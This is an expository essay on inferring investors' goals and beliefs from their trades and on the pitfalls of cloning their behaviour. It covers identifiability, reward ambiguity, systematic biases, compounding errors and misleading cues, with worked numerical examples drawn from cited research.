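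The utility score may also have little to do with the individual. Every model's ranking matches recent return and utility almost equally well. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the market, where the stocks with the best recent returns also tended to have the highest utility. The utility formula also contributes, because its first term is recent return and the penalty in the fit shrinks λ and γ towards zero. If both were zero, the utility ranking would be a ranking by recent return, the same for all ten people.

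### Judging choices by a utility fitted to them

Conv-FinRe treats a purchase that conflicts with the fitted utility as noise. A reasonable argument for this is that a single purchase may reflect a bad mood or an alarming headline, and an estimate based on many purchases averages out such influences.

However, averaging removes only random errors. Suppose someone buys whatever has caught her attention, as the investors studied by Barber and Odean often did. Stocks with large rises and falls stand out, so she will repeatedly buy volatile stocks. The fit will give her a low or even negative λ, as if she enjoyed risk, and an adviser who uses it will mistake her habit for a preference and recommend more of the same.

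Sensible choices can also count as noise, because the formula scores each stock separately and ignores what the person already owns. Someone who has bought Amazon three times and now buys Verizon to spread her risk may appear to be making a mistake. The formula also uses the past week's return as the return the person expects, so a bargain hunter who expects fallen stocks to recover will seem to like drawdowns.

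The standard is partly circular because Wang and colleagues estimated λ and γ from all 23 of a person's decisions, then used them to judge recommendations at the same 23 steps. Fitting the utility to the first 15 decisions and testing it on the last eight would show whether it describes anything stable. Another check would be to compare λ and γ with the questionnaire answers about risk, which don't depend on the purchases. Without such checks, the utility score mainly measures how well advice fits a two-number summary of past purchases. It could become a standard for good advice if there were separate evidence that the summary reflects what the person wants.

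### Inferring what traders expect

The bargain hunter's problem is one of belief, and the same equations can be solved for beliefs. For the investor with 60% of her money in a fund, the analyst can fix θ and calculate the return she must expect. With a θ of 2.5, she expects the fund to return 6 percentage points more than cash, and with a θ of 4, she expects 9.6 points more. The Black-Litterman model, a standard tool in portfolio management, does this for the market as a whole. Halperin and Feldshteyn (2018) explain in *Market Self-Learning of Signals, Impact and Optimal Trading* that the model treats the market portfolio as optimal and works backwards to the returns that would make it so.

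Putkonen, Andraszewicz and Hölscher (2025), researchers at Aalto University and ETH Zurich, tried this in *Inferring Traders’ Price Expectations from Time Series Data with POMDPs*, using records from about 800 experienced traders. Each trader traded a single stock in a simulator. The stock's price came from an index of Swiss shares, scaled to remove any overall trend. The researchers assumed that every trader was indifferent to risk, wanted to earn as much as possible by the end and traded optimally given how they expected the price to move.

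They described an expectation as a price path in three stretches, each with its own trend and volatility. For a given set of trends and volatilities, they generated 100 price paths and trained a program by trial and error to trade profitably on them. They then let the program trade on the price the real traders had seen, and compared how many shares it held with how many the traders held. An automated search repeated this 300 times to find the expectations that gave the closest match.

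The researchers did this for the tenth of traders with the lowest returns and the tenth with the highest. For the worst traders, the best match was expecting the price to rise for the first two stretches and then fall. The program's holdings had a correlation of 0.91 with theirs across trading days. For the best traders, the inferred price expectation was roughly flat and then fell, but the correlation was only 0.55. Putkonen and colleagues suggest that the best traders followed trends in a way the model left out.

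The 0.91 describes holdings averaged over about 80 people. The researchers note that the worst traders used a wide range of strategies, so their average holdings may match an expectation that few of them had. The researchers also found that quite different expectations, such as rising and falling prices, could fit about equally well. They recommend testing whether the method can recover known expectations from simulated trades, and showing real traders chosen price paths to see how they trade in response. Until those tests are done, the result is best read as one set of beliefs that would explain the average trades.

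The assumption that people act fully on their beliefs is a particular concern because the Vanguard clients surveyed by Giglio and colleagues acted on theirs only weakly. An analyst who inferred these clients' expectations from their portfolios would greatly underestimate how much those expectations differed.

Beliefs are easier to infer when the goal is known. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that inferred what servers believed about their chances after serving in each direction. It was safe to assume that the players wanted to win, but investors' goals vary much more.

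### Rewards from order books and trading rules

*Towards Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Limit Order Book Dynamics* (Roa-Vicens, Chtourou and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt to recover a trader's reward from an order book, the list of outstanding offers to buy and sell. The researchers simulated a market with three simple traders and one "expert", a program that maximised a reward they had chosen. In one version, the reward was the number of orders the expert matched. In another, the reward also fell when the expert held a large position, and it followed a curve that economists use to represent risk aversion.

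The experiments tested three methods on between 512 and 16,384 demonstrations. All three did fairly well on the simple reward. On the curved reward, the method that assumed a weighted sum of features did clearly worse than the two more flexible methods, even with plenty of data.

Roa-Vicens and colleagues scored each inferred reward by how much of the true reward a trader would earn by following the inferred one in the same market. They did not compare the two rewards directly, because several rewards can produce the same behaviour. An inferred reward could therefore get a perfect score and still lead to wrong predictions once the market changed.

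A current version of the idea, adversarial learning, trains two networks against each other. One trades, and the other estimates the probability that a given trade came from the first network rather than from the demonstrations. The trading network earns more reward the lower this probability is. If the imitation becomes perfect, the probability is 50% for every trade, so every trade earns the same reward and no preference can be inferred from the reward. Rawat and Rust add that this reward also depends on the training environment. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot trained this way failed completely when researchers disabled two of its legs. A variant designed to separate the reward from the environment learned to crawl.

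Orra, Choudhary and Thakur (2026), in *Learning Stock Trading Policies via Barycenter-Based Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the basic adversarial method to train a program that trades stocks. The demonstrations came from five "experts", none of them human. Four were mechanical rules, such as buying stocks that have recently risen, and the fifth was another trading program. Orra and colleagues blended the experts' trades, giving more weight to experts with better returns for their risk, and trained their program to imitate the blend on data from 2010 to 2020. They then trained it further to maximise profits on data from 2021 to 2023.

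From January 2024 to September 2025, the program earned 54% on the stocks in the Dow Jones index, while the index rose 23%. It also had the highest returns of the methods tested in the British, Indian and Taiwanese markets. This is good evidence that imitation can give a trading program a useful start, but it isn't evidence about inferring intent. The program didn't faithfully copy even its mechanical experts, which earned between 24% and 32% on the Dow Jones stocks when tested alone.

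## Why the same choices fit different intentions

An analyst usually has to assume an investor's beliefs to infer her preferences, and vice versa. An analyst who knows neither may be unable to determine them from any amount of data. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of a given kind would single out its true value. An investor's aversion to risk is often not identifiable from her trades, even with an endless and error-free record.

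### One portfolio, two explanations

Suppose an investor keeps half her savings in a stock fund and half in cash. In Merton's formula, the fund's share of her savings is its expected excess return (the return above that of cash) divided by her risk aversion, γ, times the fund's variance. If the fund's volatility is 20%, its variance is 0.04. With a γ of 2, she must expect an excess return of 4% a year, since 0.04 / (2 × 0.04) = 0.5, and with a γ of 4, she must expect 8%. The same split therefore fits an investor who is fairly relaxed about risk and expects a low return, or one who is cautious and expects a high return.

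A longer record helps only if the right thing changes. The table shows what the formula predicts under each explanation.

| Change | γ = 2, expects 4% | γ = 4, expects 8% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Volatility rises to 25% | 32% | 32% |
| A 20% tax on the excess return, with a matching refund when it is negative | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| The fund starts to charge 1% a year | 37.5% | 43.75% |
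| News raises her expected return by 2 points | 75% | 62.5% |

If her expected return stays the same, changes in volatility never distinguish the two explanations, because variance affects both in the same proportion. The tax doesn't distinguish them either, because it reduces her expected gain by 20% but the variance by 36%, so she buys more of the fund under either explanation.

The fee reduces the expected return by its full amount, so it matters more to someone who expects only 4%. It lowers her share by the fee divided by the product of γ and the variance, which is 12.5 percentage points if γ is 2 and 6.25 if γ is 4. An analyst who knows the fee can therefore work out γ from the change in her share, and then her expected return.

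Both explanations fit perfectly until the fee arrives. If volatility were the only thing that changed before then, both would also pass a test on later trades, so passing wouldn't show that the analyst had found her real preferences.

The investor also has to notice the fee and act on it. If she never reads about it, she will keep 50% in the fund, and an analyst who assumes she did read about it will conclude that she is infinitely risk-averse.

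### Rewards that differ without changing a trade

Many rewards fit the same sequences of trades, even if the analyst knows exactly what the investor expects and how she chooses. Rawat and Rust explain this by counting unknowns. Suppose an investor can be in ten situations and can either sell or keep her shares in each. Her policy consists of ten probabilities, one for each situation, but her rewards consist of 20 numbers, one for each action in each situation. If the analyst doesn't know her beliefs about what happens next, those add another 180 unknowns.

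One way to build a second reward that produces the same behaviour is to pick any number h for each situation and set

new reward = old reward + β × expected h of the next situation − h of the current situation,

where β is the discount factor. Take an investor who cares only about money, with a β of 0.99 a month. Set h to $0 when she holds shares and $100 when she holds cash. Under the new reward she enjoys selling, as much as she would enjoy receiving $99. She also dislikes holding cash, at $1 a month, and dislikes buying shares again, at $100. However long she stays in cash after a sale, these later costs have a present value of exactly $99, so the pleasure of selling never changes her decision.

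Now suppose her broker begins to reinvest the proceeds of every sale in other shares immediately. If she enjoys selling, she would no longer pay the later costs, so she could gain the equivalent of $99 every month by selling. If she cares only about money, she would have no such reason to sell. Her record before the change would be the same in either case.

According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), no amount of data can rule out such changes if the reward may depend on both the situation and the action. The ambiguity can disappear if the reward depends only on the situation. In this example, that assumption would exclude the pleasure of selling, but it would do so even for investors who feel it.

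An even simpler reward always fits, which is the log of each choice's probability. If an investor sells on 30% of the days when a stock is up 20%, selling gets a reward of log 0.3, or −1.20, and keeping gets log 0.7, or −0.36. Rewards in every other situation are set the same way. With a noise scale of 1, the logit rule turns these numbers back into 30% and 70%. The value of every later situation is zero, so planning ahead doesn't affect the choices. Rawat and Rust call this estimate trivial. It is a behavioural clone written as a reward, and it gives no more information than the clone about what the investor would do under a new tax.

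### Any goal fits some way of choosing

In these examples the analyst knew how the investor turned her goals into trades. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an analyst who doesn't. They use the word planner for everything that connects what a person wants with what she does, including her mistakes and biases:

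policy = planner(reward).

They also assume the analyst knows the policy perfectly. The analyst can therefore predict everything the person will do in that environment, and only has to work out which planner and reward produced the policy.

Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner could ignore the reward and always produce that policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward.

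Three of the resulting explanations are especially simple. The last column shows what an adviser who believed each one would recommend.

| Explanation | What the investor wants | How she chooses | Best advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Nothing | Follows fixed rules, whatever the reward | Anything |
| Greedy | To take exactly the actions she takes | Picks the highest immediate reward | Her usual trades |
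| Reversed | To avoid exactly the actions she takes | Picks the lowest immediate reward | Anything except her usual trades |

All three explanations are absurd, but each predicts her trades perfectly. Every sensible explanation also has an opposite that fits the same trades. For example, the trades of an investor who wants to be rich and chooses fairly well are equally consistent with her wanting to be poor and choosing correspondingly badly.

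Scientists usually reject such explanations with Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out its planner and reward. Adding a few lines to the shortest such program that fits the investor's behaviour applies the planner to the reward, which gives her policy, and a few more lines turn that policy into any of the three explanations in the table. Each of the three is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest explanation. The reversed twin of the true explanation is about as long as the original, because it adds only two minus signs.

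These proofs assume what Armstrong and Mindermann call a reasonable language, meaning a programming language in which the extra steps are short. The assumption is necessary because someone could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character and all the others are extremely long.

They conjecture, but do not prove, that the true explanation is longer than the absurd ones. Their main argument is that a true explanation must specify which of a person's habits are mistakes. An investor who refuses to sell a losing stock may be making an error, or she may dislike admitting a loss enough to accept a lower return. Her trades don't show which is true, so the explanation must include this as extra information. They add that people from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and that people even disagree with their own earlier answers.

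This argument is weaker than the proofs. The investor's trades came from a person with goals, so the shortest program that reproduces them may well contain those goals and her way of pursuing them. The absurd explanations would then be a few lines of code longer than the true one, because they would also have to include her goals and methods to generate the trades. Strictly preferring the shortest program would then favour the true explanation over the absurd ones. It still wouldn't reliably rule out the reversed twin, because the programming language may determine which of the two is shorter.

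An adviser, human or automated, who acts on the inferred goal may harm the person they advise. If no reward can be ruled out, every course of action does at least half the worst possible harm under some reward. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from earlier work on corrupted rewards. They conclude that inferring preferences requires assumptions about the person that can't be learned from her behaviour, not that it is hopeless.

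### Which differences matter

Two rewards can differ in ways that don't matter for the analyst's purpose. Skalse and Abate therefore ask whether all the rewards that fit a person's behaviour give the same answer for a particular use. One such use is finding the best policy, and a more demanding one is ranking all policies correctly.

They prove that if the person follows the logit rule, and the analyst knows her beliefs and discount factor, every reward that fits ranks all policies the same way. The ambiguity is then harmless as long as she stays in the same environment. Someone who always chooses the best option reveals less. If an investor always picks a certain fund, her record doesn't show whether she would prefer bonds or cash if the fund closed. If she occasionally picked bonds or cash instead, those choices would show which she prefers.

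The guarantee no longer holds when the environment changes. Suppose selling a stock is worth 6 to an investor, and the stock is equally likely to rise or fall if she keeps it. Keeping it might be worth 5 whatever happens. Or it might be worth 1,000 if the stock rises and −990 if it falls, which also averages 5. In both cases she will sell more often than not. If the chance of a rise goes up to 51%, keeping the stock is still worth 5 in the first case, but in the second it is worth 24.9 on average, so she will usually keep it.

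The change in the odds was tiny, but the two rewards now lead to opposite choices. Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen after any change in what follows from a person's actions, and after almost any change in the discount factor. On their scale from 0 to 1, two rewards that fit the old behaviour can differ by 1, the maximum, in the new environment.

This result describes the worst case. A reward of 1,000 for a rise and −990 for a fall is strange, and an analyst could exclude it by assuming that rewards are moderate. The trades alone would not justify excluding it, because they fit both rewards equally well.

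### Mistaking a bias for noise

Most methods assume that people choose the best option with some random error. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested what happens when the errors are systematic. They used simulated people because a real person's true reward is unknown, so the inferred reward can't be checked against it.

The main test used 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with ten situations, two actions and 64 possible rewards. A simulated person with one of these rewards and a known bias took up to 30 actions, and a program calculated the probability of each reward from what it observed. The biases included short-sightedness, optimism, loss aversion and false beliefs about how much control the person has over events. The score was the log loss, −log(probability given to the true reward), so lower is better.

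When the program treated a biased person as merely noisy, its results could be worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its initial probabilities. A trading example shows how this can happen. Suppose a country taxes gains less on shares held for a year, and an investor cares about tax but never looks more than a month ahead. She sells five winning stocks after ten months each. An analyst starts with a 50% probability that she cares about tax. The analyst assumes that someone who cares would sell this early 20% of the time, by mistake, and someone who doesn't care would do so 50% of the time. After five early sales, the odds that she doesn't care are

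(0.5 / 0.2)⁵ ≈ 98 to 1.

The analyst now gives the true explanation a probability of 1%, down from 50%. Because the investor's mistakes are all in the same direction, more early sales will lower it further.

When the program knew the bias, biased behaviour could reveal more than rational behaviour. In the main test, this was true of every bias except loss aversion, at one or more strengths of the bias. The exception matters for studying investors because loss aversion is the bias that prospect theory relies on most.

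A rational person may act the same way whatever her goals. In another test, a simulated walker had to reach one of two prizes near a hole. From certain positions, a rational walker moved away from the hole whichever prize was larger. An optimistic walker headed for the larger prize, revealing which one it was. Similarly, a sensible investor might avoid two overpriced stocks whichever she prefers, while an overconfident one buys the stock she likes.

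Chan and colleagues also simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four possible rewards and a planning horizon of three, five or seven steps. With three steps, the log loss was 0.690, which corresponds to a probability of about 50% for the true reward. It was 0.824 (about 44%) with five steps and 1.383 (25%, the same as guessing at random) with seven. The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four rewards, whereas drivers with shorter horizons went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed.

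An analyst rarely knows a real person's bias exactly. But in many of the tests, the program did much better by assuming the right type of bias at the wrong strength than by assuming noise. Assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness also worked better than assuming noise. Someone studying the tax example might therefore gain a lot just by allowing for a short horizon, without knowing whether it is one month or three. But real investors probably have several biases at once, which none of the tests included.

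### How far a small error can spread

An analyst's model of how people choose will always be slightly wrong, so it matters whether small errors in the model lead to only small errors in the conclusions. Skalse and Abate find that this depends on the kind of error. Assuming the wrong amount of noise is harmless if the analyst only needs to rank policies in the same environment. In the earlier example of two stocks, an analyst who assumed the wrong noise scale misjudged the investor's aversion to risk but still concluded correctly that the investor preferred stock B. If the analyst only needs to find the best policy, it is enough that the investor takes the best action more often than any other. A systematic bias can violate even this condition. An analyst who assumes that the investor never makes mistakes is not protected against modelling errors in this way.

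Errors about the discount factor or about what a person expects are more dangerous. Suppose an investor sells for $120 today although she expects $126 in a year. An analyst who assumes a yearly discount factor of 0.97 values the later sale at about $122 and has to assume some other motive for selling now, such as a dislike of risk. If her discount factor is really 0.94, the later sale is worth about $118 to her, and impatience alone explains her choice. Skalse and Abate prove that an error of this kind, however small, can lead to a large error in the inferred reward.

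Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) begin *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* with a similar warning but reach a more hopeful conclusion. For any record of choices on a continuous scale, such as how many dollars to invest, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the analyst assumes but has a very different reward. They do this by changing the person's choice probabilities only in tiny intervals around the recorded choices. If the record contains an investment of $1,237.50, the constructed person is unusually likely to invest almost exactly that amount under certain rewards. This hardly changes her overall behaviour but greatly changes which reward makes the record most likely.

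Nobody is likely to meet such a person. Hong and colleagues therefore add a condition, strong log-concavity, which roughly means that the fit has a single clear peak and gets steadily worse on either side of it. They then prove that

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average error in the model of the person,

where c is larger if the peak is sharper. The error in the model is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the assumed probabilities are from the true ones. Halving it halves the upper limit on the error in the reward.

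Hong and colleagues also tested this with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player has to land a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a clone on the pooled games and used its behaviour to infer where the pad was. They first assumed near-perfect play, then moved the assumed behaviour step by step towards the clone's. The estimate of the pad's position improved as they did so, and they saw no sign of a small modelling error causing a large mistake.

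The position of a landing pad is a single number, so inferring it is much easier than working out what an investor wants. Skalse and Abate also object to how Hong and colleagues measure errors. A reward of 0.01 for selling and 0 for keeping is numerically close to a reward of 0 for selling and 0.01 for keeping, but the two favour opposite actions. Multiplying every reward by 100 changes the numbers a lot without changing which action is best. They add that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward fits best, which is rarely true, and don't establish when their condition holds.

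The two sets of results are compatible because they allow for different numbers of possible rewards. In the example of the investor with half her savings in the fund, suppose the analyst has only γ left to estimate. If he assumes she expects a return of 5% when she expects 4%, he will estimate γ as 2.5 instead of 2, which is a tolerable error. If the reward can take any form, the same mistake about her beliefs could produce almost any estimate of her reward. A simple formula limits the effect of small errors, but if the formula is wrong, it may exclude the investor's real goal.

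### Ways to narrow the possibilities

People constantly infer each other's goals and often agree, even though the theorems apply to them too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and which behaviour counts as a mistake. One obvious assumption about investors is that they prefer more money to less, other things being equal. This rules out the reversed twin of the investor who wants to be rich. The assumption can't be inferred from her trades, but she could confirm it if asked.

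Economists often make a more specific assumption: that the reward of one action, called the anchor action, is known in every situation. In the example with the broker, an analyst could assume that keeping shares and staying in cash both have a reward of zero apart from money. Then only an investor who cares about money alone fits the observed choices. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) applies an anchor in a second step, after estimating the person's policy, so it is clear which part of the answer comes from the data. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong anchor still gives a perfect fit. If the investor actually dislikes holding cash, the analyst will not notice the mistake until the broker changes the rules.

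Another approach is to observe the same person in several environments. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments are enough to identify the reward, up to a constant, if the consequences of each action differ enough between them. The broker's new rule creates a second environment, so the investor's trades before and after it could show whether she enjoys selling. The proof assumes that the analyst knows how she makes choices and that she makes them the same way in both environments. If an investor ignores a new fee, observing her under ten different fees won't show whether she is content with the fund or has never looked at the charges. For this reason, Armstrong and Mindermann consider unknown irrationality a harder problem than the other ambiguities.

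Some uses don't require the analyst to identify a single reward. Rawat and Rust point to recent work on predictions that are the same for every reward that fits. For example, the investor will reduce her share to 32% in response to higher volatility whether her γ is 2 or 4. For other changes, the analyst can give a range. If the analyst assumes that this investor's γ is between 3 and 10, a fee of 1% should reduce her share from 50% to between 41.7% and 47.5%. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) develops this idea for cases where a person's beliefs are also uncertain, and examines which actions remain possible after a change.

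Such a range may be good enough for a fund company that wants to know how much money it will lose, but it is less useful for judging how much the fund matters to her. By the same formula, access to the fund is worth 1% of her savings a year if her γ is 2 and she expects 4%, but 2% if her γ is 4 and she expects 8%.

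## Compounding errors and misleading cues

Someone who wants a program to trade for an investor may care only that it does what she would have done, not which goal explains her record. Behavioural cloning seems well suited to this, but the clones of real investors described so far only made predictions. In both *Mimicking Finance* and the tests by He and colleagues, each prediction started from the person's real holdings. A clone that trades starts each day with whatever its own earlier trades have left in the account.

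Suppose the investor never keeps more than a few hundred dollars in cash. On Monday her clone sells $6,000 of shares that she would have kept. On Tuesday it has to decide what to do with $6,000 in cash, and her record contains no example of her handling that much. This is covariate shift caused by the clone's own trade.

### From one mistake to many

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage this can do. Suppose a clone makes T decisions in a row, and in the situations the investor really faced it disagrees with her on a fraction ε of them. Take T = 20 and ε = 1%. If somebody restored her real holdings after every decision, the expected number of mistakes would be

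Tε = 20 × 0.01 = 0.2.

Without that help, the clone stays in familiar situations only until its first mistake. The chance of a first mistake somewhere in the 20 decisions is at most the sum of the chances at each one, which is again Tε, or 20%. After that, its accuracy on her record is no guide, and in the worst case it gets every remaining decision wrong. A run with a mistake in it therefore contains at most T mistakes, and the expected number is at most

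Tε × T = T²ε = 0.2 × 20 = 4.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) notes that some problems reach this limit. For example, a clone making 20 decisions might get the first wrong 20% of the time and, in familiar situations, never get the other 19 wrong. Its average error rate in familiar situations is then 1%. If it can't recover from a wrong first decision, it makes 20 mistakes a fifth of the time, or 4 on average. If the error rate were 1% at every decision, the average would be about 2, even if the clone never recovered from a mistake.

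The bound on the clone's errors grows with the square of the number of decisions. It is 16 errors over 40 decisions and 100 errors over 100 decisions, at which point it rules nothing out, because the clone can't make more errors than decisions. With the 29% error rate of the networks in *Mimicking Finance*, the bound reaches that point by the fourth decision. Such a clone won't necessarily be wrong every time, but its score on the manager's own situations doesn't guarantee anything about how it would manage the fund.

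A trading clone comes closer to the worst case when its mistakes are harder to undo. If the investor resets her portfolio to 60% shares every month, a clone that has learned this habit will correct most errors within weeks. Other mistakes can affect later decisions even after the clone reverses the trade. Suppose the clone sells her 50 shares at $120 and buys them back the next day at the same price. She still owns 50 shares, but their recorded purchase price has risen from $100 to $120. The investor might have sold the stock because of its 20% gain, but the clone keeps it because the new record shows no gain.

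There is some evidence that errors compound in models trained on real market data. *LOB-Bench* (Nagy, Frey and colleagues, 2025) tested models that generate the stream of orders and cancellations for Alphabet and Intel shares, one message at a time. As the models ran on their own output, the generated data became less and less like the real data. A test of next-message prediction would have missed this, because it always supplies the real preceding messages. These models imitate a whole market's orders, so the result doesn't show how quickly errors would grow in a model of one investor.

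### Letting the person correct the clone

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called dataset aggregation, or DAgger. Researchers first train a clone on the person's record. The clone then acts, and the person says what she would have done in each situation it reached. The researchers add these answers to the original data, train a new clone on everything, and repeat. After several rounds, the training data include the situations that the clone's mistakes lead to and what the person would do in them.

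The expected number of extra mistakes is then at most roughly uTε. Here ε is the error rate in situations the clone itself reaches, and u is the most that one mistake can add to the total if the person takes over immediately. If u is 2, the bound for 20 decisions at a 1% error rate is 0.4 instead of 4. Ross and colleagues used the method to train one program to steer a car in a racing game and another to play Super Mario Bros., and both did better than programs trained with earlier methods.

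DAgger needs the investor's choices in situations that a trading log doesn't cover. The log records what she did on 12 March with the shares she held that day, but not what she would have done with $6,000 in cash and no Ford shares. Asking her later is a poor substitute because by then she knows what the price did next, and a fund manager may have left the firm. Nobody can rerun a trading day, whereas a player in a racing game can be put back on the track at the point where the clone went wrong.

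Someone who has only logs could instead limit what the clone does. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) uses recorded data from two environments to learn when a clone should stop acting, without running the clone in the new environment. A broker could use this to return control to the client when her account no longer looks like anything in her history.

### When errors grow more slowly

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* proves that, under certain conditions, a clone's expected number of mistakes grows only in proportion to the number of decisions, rather than to its square. The training must maximise the log-likelihood, as most clones' training does. The person must always do the same thing in the same situation, follow one rule throughout rather than a different rule for each step, and have a rule that the model can represent. The chance that the clone ever departs from her during a run then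 depends on how many runs the researcher has recorded, but not on how long each run is. If that chance is 5%, the expected number of mistakes is at most 1 over 20 decisions and 2 over 40.

Investors don't fit these conditions well. An investor who sells on three out of every ten days when a stock is up 20% does different things in the same situation. The same paper shows that growth with the square can be unavoidable for such investors, unless mistakes are easy to recover from. The theory also measures data in separate runs, and an investor's account is only one run through one stretch of market history. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that errors again grow with the length of the run if the model can't represent the investor's rule. This could happen if she sells her losing stocks in December and the model has no data on the month.

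Trade size causes a further difficulty because it lies on a continuous scale. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that with continuous actions, errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems that seem well behaved. Errors grow much more slowly when there is a fixed list of possible actions. Sorting trades into "buy", "hold" and "sell" therefore helps, but the clone still has to decide how many shares to buy. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) finds that rounding continuous actions to a fixed set of values introduces an error that also adds up over the steps, and that more data won't remove it.

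These results are about copying what the person did, including her slips, but a client may prefer a clone that trades as she would without them. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study a learner that observes an expert who sometimes acts at random. The learner tries to match the same expert without the random actions. If it has only logs, the number of recorded runs it needs can grow exponentially with their length, because longer runs are much less likely to be free of slips. An expert who slips on 10% of decisions makes no slips in about 12% of runs of 20 decisions, but in only 1.5% of runs of 40. If the learner can ask the expert about the situations it reaches, the amount of data it needs grows far more slowly, even though her answers contain slips too.

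### Signals that accompany a decision

A clone can also predict a person well for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A clone that sees the dashboard can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. When that clone drives, the light stays off until the clone brakes, so it doesn't brake for a pedestrian. A clone that can't see the dashboard has to learn from the road and drives better.

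A trading log can contain the same kind of misleading cue. If it records the cash in an account at the close of each day, cash will be high on days when the investor sells, because the sale adds cash. An analyst can avoid this problem by using only data from before each trade. The investor's previous action is harder to deal with, because it does come before the trade.

De Haan and colleagues gave clones the demonstrator's previous action as an extra input in several simple control tasks and video games. In Pong, clones with this input predicted the demonstrator's moves better than those without it, but scored fewer points when they played. The researchers also cite another team's simulated driving experiment, in which a clone that received the car's recent path predicted better on unseen data than one that didn't (perplexity 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But when it drove,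 it went about half as far and had almost twice as many collisions.

The persistence baseline predicted the paper-trading volunteers well by repeating what they did the day before. If it ran the account itself, it would copy its own last action, so it would either trade every day or never trade. A clone could instead trade at random with the volunteers' probabilities, 61% after a day with a trade and 15% after a day without one. It would then trade on about 28% of days, close to the real 25%, but its timing would have nothing to do with the volunteers' reasons for trading.

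As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues train one network that can work with any subset of the inputs, then identify the subset that holds the real causes, either by asking the expert about situations where the subsets lead to different actions or by letting the clone act and measuring how well it does. The first option faces the same obstacle as DAgger. The second needs a score, and the obvious score in trading is profit, which would favour the clone that earns the most over the one that behaves most like the investor.

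*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses only one misleading cue, the previous action, and its method works from logs alone. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) points out that each type of misleading cue has so far needed its own fix, and that nobody has shown that a fix for one works on another. Trading adds a further problem, because a previous action is sometimes a real cause of the next one. An investor who splits a large purchase over four days buys on Wednesday because she began on Tuesday. Hiding previous trades from the clone would remove a misleading cue for some investors, but the clone would also lose the cue it should use to predict her Wednesday purchase.

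### Information missing from the record

Sometimes the real cause of an expert's action isn't in the data. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) describes an expert who steers in response to gusts of wind, which also turn a compass. The learner's data include the compass reading but not the wind, so it treats the compass pointing east as the reason the expert turns right. For a fund manager, the missing cause could be a phone call from a large client who is about to withdraw money.

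A clone can sometimes infer what the person knew from her earlier actions. If a manager has been selling a little of everything for three days, a client is probably leaving. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, therefore recommends using the history of past situations and actions to recover what the expert saw. But that history also contains the copycat cues. Shao's method is designed to keep the useful information while removing correlations caused by noise that even the expert could not see.

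*Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) studies records that contain a noisy measurement of the hidden cause. Suppose clients make heavy withdrawals in 20% of weeks, and the manager sells in exactly those weeks. The record doesn't show withdrawals, but it includes an outside firm's estimate of them, which correctly labels 90% of heavy weeks and 90% of normal weeks. When the estimate is "heavy", the manager sells 69% of the time. The clone learns to sell whenever the estimate is "heavy", and matches the manager's decision in 90% of weeks.

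Now the outside firm changes its method, and the estimate is right only 70% of the time. The manager behaves as before, but she now sells in just 37% of the weeks labelled "heavy". The clone still sells in all of them, and its accuracy falls to 70%. A longer record from before the change would only make the clone's estimate of the 69% more precise. Bo and Ghassami show that no amount of old data removes this bias, and that leaving out the measurement doesn't always remove it either.

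Bo and Ghassami propose a different target: the action the person would take most often in a given situation if the hidden cause varied as it usually does. Their method, CausIL, estimates this from the log under certain assumptions about how the measurement relates to the hidden cause. In the example, the answer is never to sell, since withdrawals are heavy in only one week in five. That is right 80% of the time under either version of the estimate, but it misses every sale. The target would also change if heavy withdrawals became common. They tested CausIL on partly simulated data from hospital patients, where it held up better than ordinary clones after a shift, but they did not test it on trades.

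Imitation can work surprisingly well in the opposite case, where the record contains more than the person saw. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues, 2025), people guided a robot arm to push pegs of various shapes into matching holes. For some demonstrations, software hid the shape of the hole from the person but kept it in the recording. People who could see the shape inserted the peg more or less directly, while those who couldn't had to feel their way, which took longer but worked for any shape.

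The researchers trained clones on a square and a star and tested them on two new shapes, a plus and an ellipse.

| What the demonstrator saw | Demonstrator's success | Clone's success on the plus | Clone's success on the ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 20% | 17% |
| Images with moderate noise | 96% | 96% | 79% |
| Images with heavy noise | 58% | 21% | 54% |
| Images with the hole hidden | 100% | 100% | 96% |

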